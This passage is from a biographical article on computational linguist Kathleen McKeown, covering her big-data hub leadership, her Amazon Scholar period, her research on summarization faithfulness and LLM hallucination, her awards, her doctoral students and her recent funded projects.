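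In 2015 the NSF chose Columbia to coordinate the Northeast Big Data Innovation Hub, with McKeown as principal investigator. It was one of four regional hubs that together covered all 50 states. The four hubs had commitments from 281 organizations and initial funding of more than $5 million, according to Ross (2015), in *iSchool Researcher to Participate in NSF's Northeast Big Data Innovation Hub*. The Northeast hub covered nine states and received $1.25 million for three years to help universities, companies, government and nonprofits share data and tools. Penn State's *Exploring big data's potential for the Northeast* lists the hub's subjects as health care, energy, finance, urbanization, natural science and education. McKeown's curriculum vitae gives the number of participating organizations as 99. When the NSF later renewed the hub with $4 million, the hub had more than 200 partners, according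 to Columbia University's *NSF Awards $4 Million to Columbia-led Northeast Big Data Innovation Hub*.

McKeown's research in these years moved beyond published news. Her group worked on hourly updates during disasters and on messages that might persuade people to use less electricity. It also studied how people influence one another on social media. With Desmond Patton, a professor of social work, she analyzed expressions of grief in Twitter posts by young people involved in gangs.

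Her curriculum vitae dates the directorship to 2012–2018, but her homepage gives June 2017 as the end. Columbia Engineering's announcement supports the earlier date. It lists June 30, 2017, as the end of McKeown and Culligan's second terms and names Jeannette Wing as the next director. The institute, previously part of the engineering school, then became university-wide. In October 2017, McKeown began leading SCRIPTS, a $13.9 million project on searching, translating and summarizing material across languages, with funding from IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services.

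## Amazon, learned societies and large language models, 2019–2026

In 2019 McKeown became an Amazon Scholar, working part-time on research at Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud-computing business, while keeping her university post. Amazon Science's *Amazon Scholar Kathleen McKeown receives dual honors* lists her subjects there as text summarization, language generation, question answering, multilingual applications and multimedia explanation, which she had first studied with COMET.

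It is unclear when McKeown stopped being an Amazon Scholar. The biography published with *Rewriting the Past*, her keynote for the ACL's 2020 annual meeting, calls her a Scholar, as does the Amazon article from about three years after she joined. In 2025 Young wrote that Dan Roth, a professor at Penn, collaborated with McKeown "when she was an Amazon Scholar in 2021 and 2022". The past tense suggests that she had left by then, but the years seem to refer to the collaboration rather than her whole time as a Scholar, which began in 2019. The biography on Columbia University's commencement site does not mention Amazon, and neither does the list of appointments in her 2025 curriculum vitae, though that list contains only Columbia posts.

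Amazon also funded her research at Columbia. McKeown's curriculum vitae lists three awards, worth $320,000 in all:

- $150,000 in February 2021 for "extremely abstractive" summarization, through a joint Columbia and Amazon center for artificial intelligence
- $70,000 in March 2021 for detecting emotional reactions to events
- $100,000 for 2023–2024, shared with her colleague Carl Vondrick, for describing and interpreting works of art

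These were small sums beside her government grants, several of which exceeded $1 million.

### Names missing from the source

By 2019 neural networks could write fluent summaries, and fluency had been the main difficulty for sentence fusion. The summaries were less reliable in their factual consistency, or faithfulness, which means saying only what the source supports. Researchers call unsupported content a hallucination.

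*Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (Nan, Nallapati and colleagues, 2021) studied one common kind of factual inconsistency, in which a summary includes the name of a person, place or organization that does not appear in the source. All eight authors worked at Amazon Web Services, and only McKeown also listed a university affiliation.

The training data caused part of the problem. A summarization model learns from pairs of articles and human-written summaries. One widely used collection, XSum, uses the opening sentence of a BBC article as the summary and the rest as the source. The opening sentence often contains a name that the rest omits, so a model trained on such pairs learns to add names that are not in the source.

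To measure this, the researchers used a program to find the names in a summary and calculate the share that also appeared in the source. A summary could score well by mentioning just one unimportant name from the source, so they also compared its names with those in a human-written summary.

Nan and colleagues' simplest remedy was to filter the training data. They deleted any summary sentence that contained a name missing from the article, and dropped the whole article-summary pair if that was the only sentence. They found that filtering alone reduced the problem. Training the model to also pick out the names in an article that belonged in a summary improved the scores again, as did having it write a list of names before the summary.

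A check of this kind cannot tell whether a summary uses a name correctly. Newsblaster's mistake about the church attack came from the same weakness. It reported the number of people detained, which did appear in one of the articles, as the death toll.

### Errors in summaries of conversations

Most research on factual consistency used news. *TofuEval* (Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues, 2024) examined whether progress on news carried over to conversations, where information is spread over many turns and several speakers. McKeown was listed last of the fourteen authors, most of whom worked at Amazon.

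The study used LLMs of various sizes to summarize what was said about a particular topic in each of 100 conversations, half of them broadcast interviews and half city council meetings. Human annotators then judged whether each sentence of the summaries was consistent with the conversation, and explained each error. Models of every size made a substantial number of errors, including crediting remarks to the wrong person and presenting opinions as facts.

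The team also tested whether LLMs could do the checking, by asking them to decide whether a sentence was consistent with the conversation. The LLMs, including GPT-4, performed poorly, and smaller programs built to detect factual errors could outperform them.

Both papers are now out of date as measurements of what models can do. Nan and colleagues worked with models from before ChatGPT, and GPT-4 dates from 2023. Researchers still ask the questions TofuEval raised, and two papers from 2026, *DIAL-SUMMER* and *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, cite it. Later results differ on its two main findings.

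Errors in the summaries themselves have persisted. *Reasoning or Not?* (2025) compared reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, with ordinary LLMs on summaries of conversations. The extra steps did not consistently improve the summaries, and often made them longer and less faithful. In 2026 Dilek Hakkani-Tur of the University of Illinois, who works with McKeown, said that models still invented speakers' names and details of conversations, especially when the conversations were long.

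The finding that LLMs are poor judges has held up less well. *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (Ri, Deas and McKeown, 2025) compared automatic measures with human judgments of summaries of political views. Measures based on language models performed well and did better than traditional ones. The task was different, so this does not directly overturn the earlier finding, but it is a reason not to apply that finding to newer models.

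McKeown's group has also questioned whether every sentence in a summary can be judged right or wrong. For an earlier paper, *Reading Subtext*, Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked writers for unpublished short stories, which the models could not have seen in training, and had the writers judge the summaries. GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 each made mistakes about the story in more than half of their summaries. But some claims about a story depend on inferences that one careful reader accepts and another rejects.

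*Is the Top Still Spinning?* (Subbiah, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaced the yes-or-no judgment of faithfulness with a score based on how much an LLM has to edit a summary to make its claims unambiguous. Annotators' agreement on whether claims were faithful rose by 21 percentage points. This suggests that some of the earlier disagreement came from the yes-or-no question rather than from careless annotators.

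### Learned societies and the IEEE award

The American Academy of Arts and Sciences announced McKeown's election in April 2019. That October, a paper she wrote with her doctoral student Chris Kedzie won the best paper award at the International Natural Language Generation Conference in Tokyo. Neural networks that turn data into text often fail to express the data correctly. In the paper, Kedzie and McKeown had a model produce extra training examples for itself, after which even simple models gave accurate results.

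The American Philosophical Society elected her next, almost certainly in 2022. Her curriculum vitae gives the year as 2023, but the society's own announcement was titled *The American Philosophical Society Welcomes New Members for 2022*, and the Amazon article, which appears to date from 2022, also reports the election. The society had 975 members at the time and had elected 5,787 people since Benjamin Franklin founded it in 1743.

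The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) gave McKeown its 2023 Innovation in Societal Infrastructure Award, which recognizes uses of information technology in systems that serve the public. It cited her research on social media, news summarization and crises, and a digital library for patient care.

The library was an older project, which the NSF funded with $5 million from 1999 to 2004. McKeown ran it with specialists in medical informatics, image search and language. It was meant to give people search results and summaries of medical information suited to the individual patient. McKeown told Amazon Science that she had more recently concentrated for ten years on research "that can have an impact on society".

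### The Lifetime Achievement Award

The ACL gave McKeown its Lifetime Achievement Award in 2025. Its announcement cites a 43-year career of "outstanding, creative, and prolific research" in language generation, summarization and the analysis of social media. The 43 years run from her doctorate in 1982. "ACL has been my home since the very beginning of my career," she told Columbia. She was the 24th recipient on the ACL's list. The first, in 2002, was Joshi, her doctoral supervisor.

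At the same meeting, her Columbia colleague Julia Hirschberg received the ACL's distinguished service award. It is named after Dragomir Radev, McKeown's former student and her coauthor on SUMMONS, who died in 2023.

McKeown gave her acceptance speech in Vienna on July 30, 2025. It lasted about an hour and ended in a long standing ovation. She traced how her early research led to her current work and showed videos of her students describing their research and where they thought the field was going. The journal *Computational Linguistics* published an approximate transcript, dedicated to her students, on July 1, 2026.

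In the speech, she also discussed what universities should do now that companies dominate research on LLMs. According to Columbia's summary, she called on academic researchers to balance industry's focus by studying small models and ways to control and interpret models, and by doing ethical research that benefits society.

*Latent Space Interpretation for Stylistic Analysis and Explainable Authorship Attribution* (Alshomary, Ri and colleagues, 2025), a paper from McKeown's group, is about programs that identify who wrote a text. Such programs represent a writer's style as a long list of numbers, which a person cannot read. The researchers used an LLM to describe in words the styles that different regions of this numerical space represent. People who had these explanations did 20 percent better on average at identifying authors themselves.

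In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether an LLM's explanations of its own behavior let people predict what it would write for a slightly different input. The explanations worked for news summaries, but much less well for medical suggestions.

### Doctoral students

McKeown's 2025 curriculum vitae lists five current students and 40 doctoral graduates, from Cécile Paris in the 1980s to four people who finished in 2024. Several graduates became prominent in the field. Regina Barzilay is a professor at MIT, Pascale Fung at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, and Min-Yen Kan at the National University of Singapore. Radev was a professor at Yale. Noémie Elhadad stayed at Columbia, in biomedical informatics, and Paris became a chief research scientist at CSIRO, Australia's national science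 agency.

The list also shows a shift from universities to companies. Of the 25 people who graduated by 2007, 13 are listed in university or college posts, compared with only 2 of the 15 who have graduated since 2011 (Jessica Ouyang at the University of Texas at Dallas and Emily Allaway at the University of Edinburgh). Most of the other recent graduates went to technology companies, among them Yanda Chen at Anthropic and Faisal Ladhak at Nvidia. These figures are only a rough guide, because recent graduates have had less time to move back to a university and some of the older entries may be out of date.

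Young reports that some of McKeown's most influential projects began as students' ideas. McKeown has also supported researchers outside her own group. By her count, she has written 68 letters since 2000 for faculty members seeking jobs, tenure or awards.

### CEDAR and the study of hallucination

Government agencies have paid for most of McKeown's recent research. The table lists the larger and more recent awards from her curriculum vitae. The amounts for CHARM and CEDAR include money for other universities. DARPA is the research agency of the US Defense Department.

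| Subject | Funder | Dates | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion and communication across cultures (CHARM) | DARPA | 2022–2025 | $5,071,300 |
| Identifying or disguising authors by style (PAUSIT) | IARPA | 2022–2026 | $2,590,851 |
| Risks in LLMs (CEDAR) | IARPA | 2025–2027 | $2,110,428 |
| Expressions of Black grief online | NSF | 2021–2025 | $1,200,000 |
| Artistic style in images | Columbia's Data Science Institute | 2025–2026 | $125,000 |
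| Fair summaries of marginalized groups' opinions | Knight Foundation | 2024 | $80,000 |

CEDAR (Characterizing, Explaining and Defending Against Risks in LLMs) continues McKeown's work on factual consistency. She leads the project, working with four Columbia colleagues and partners at four other universities. Her curriculum vitae does not name the funder, but Adams (2026), in *CEDAR project aims to reduce LLM hallucinations*, identifies it as IARPA, through its BENGAL program. The curriculum vitae dates CEDAR from March 2025 to February 2027, but IARPA's *BENGAL* describes a two-year effort that begins in 2026.

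Intelligence agencies want to use LLMs to summarize material in many languages, and they need to trace each statement to its source. BENGAL covers three risks: hallucination, leaks of sensitive information, and unreliable or deliberately corrupted sources. Columbia is one of five lead organizations, and Los Alamos National Laboratory tests the results.

CEDAR focuses on hallucination, which it must reduce without suppressing reasonable inferences. If a report says a minister landed in Paris, a summary may say the minister was in France, even though the report never mentions France. A checker that accepted only what the source states outright would reject that sentence.

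One part of the project tries to detect when a model lacks the knowledge to answer a question. The usual approach is to ask the same question several times and measure how much the answers vary. Hakkani-Tur's group in Illinois instead tracks how consistent the answers stay as it raises the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random. A lucky guess should become inconsistent at a lower temperature than a well-learned answer. Hakkani-Tur says that this works better than the standard measure of variation, though the article gives no figures. No method yet detects the error when a model gives the same wrong answer at every temperature, because that answer is as consistent as a well-learned one.

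The Illinois researchers have also found that LLMs agree more readily with earlier statements in a conversation when those statements appear to come from a person. The researchers are therefore trying two changes to the input: turning the conversation into a plain list of facts, and attributing its statements to software agents.

McKeown also contributed to a theory of why some hallucinations occur. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, argue that a fact a model has met very often can crowd out a related but rarer one, so that the model fills in the wrong details even when its training data were accurate. They found that the rate of such errors follows a logarithmic law:

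error rate ≈ *a* + *b* log *x*

Here *x* can be the popularity of the knowledge, its length or the size of the model, and *a* and *b* are constants. Each doubling of *x* adds the same amount to the error rate, so a larger model has a higher rate of this kind of error if nothing else changes. The researchers used the idea to design a new way of choosing a model's next words, which improved factual accuracy by 13.1 to 27.9 percent on three tests.

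### African American Language

McKeown's work with Desmond Patton on grief led to the wider question of whether language technology works for the people whose posts they were studying. The NSF project on Black grief also included the linguist Jessica Grieser and the psychiatrist Katherine Shear.

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 public collections of text for training LLMs for African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary. It made up between 0.007 and 0.18 percent of the documents, far below its speakers' share of the US population.

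The researchers also judged that more than a quarter of these texts in C4, a large collection of web pages, might strike people as inappropriate for an LLM to produce and might reinforce harmful stereotypes. Developers use automatic filters to remove poor text from such collections, and most of the filters were more likely to keep mainstream white English than African American Language. Collecting more web pages would not be enough if the same filters then removed texts in African American Language.

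In a related study, *Artificial Impressions* (2025), Deas and McKeown examined how LLMs respond to the way a user writes. They trained simple classifiers on the models' internal representations to detect patterns that resemble human stereotypes about a writer. The models were inconsistent when asked directly for their impressions, so asking a model whether it is biased is a poor test. The classifiers detected the impressions more reliably. The impressions also helped predict how good a model's answer would be and how much it would hedge.

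### Describing works of art

McKeown's newest subject is artwork. The seed grant in the table supports a study of artistic style that she runs with the Columbia art historian Noam Elcott. The study's title mentions implications for law as well as art history. She also helps lead ARNI, a national institute based at Columbia that connects research on artificial intelligence and the brain. AI Institutes' *People Directory Grid* lists her as head of ARNI's work on language and vision.

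Programs that link images and text usually learn from captions on the web, which tend to be short and literal. Such captions are of little use for a painting or a poem, where an object may stand for something else. In *Mining Contextualized Visual Associations from Images for Creativity Understanding*, Sahu, Ananthram and McKeown (2025) developed a way to collect the ideas that people might associate with the important things in a picture. They used these associations to generate 1.7 million captions, from fairly literal to quite abstract, for a standard set of photographs.

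Human judges confirmed that the captions grew more abstract but still matched the pictures. An image program trained further on these captions became better at matching pictures with poems and visual metaphors. The captions describe ordinary photographs, so the study does not show that the method can interpret a painting.
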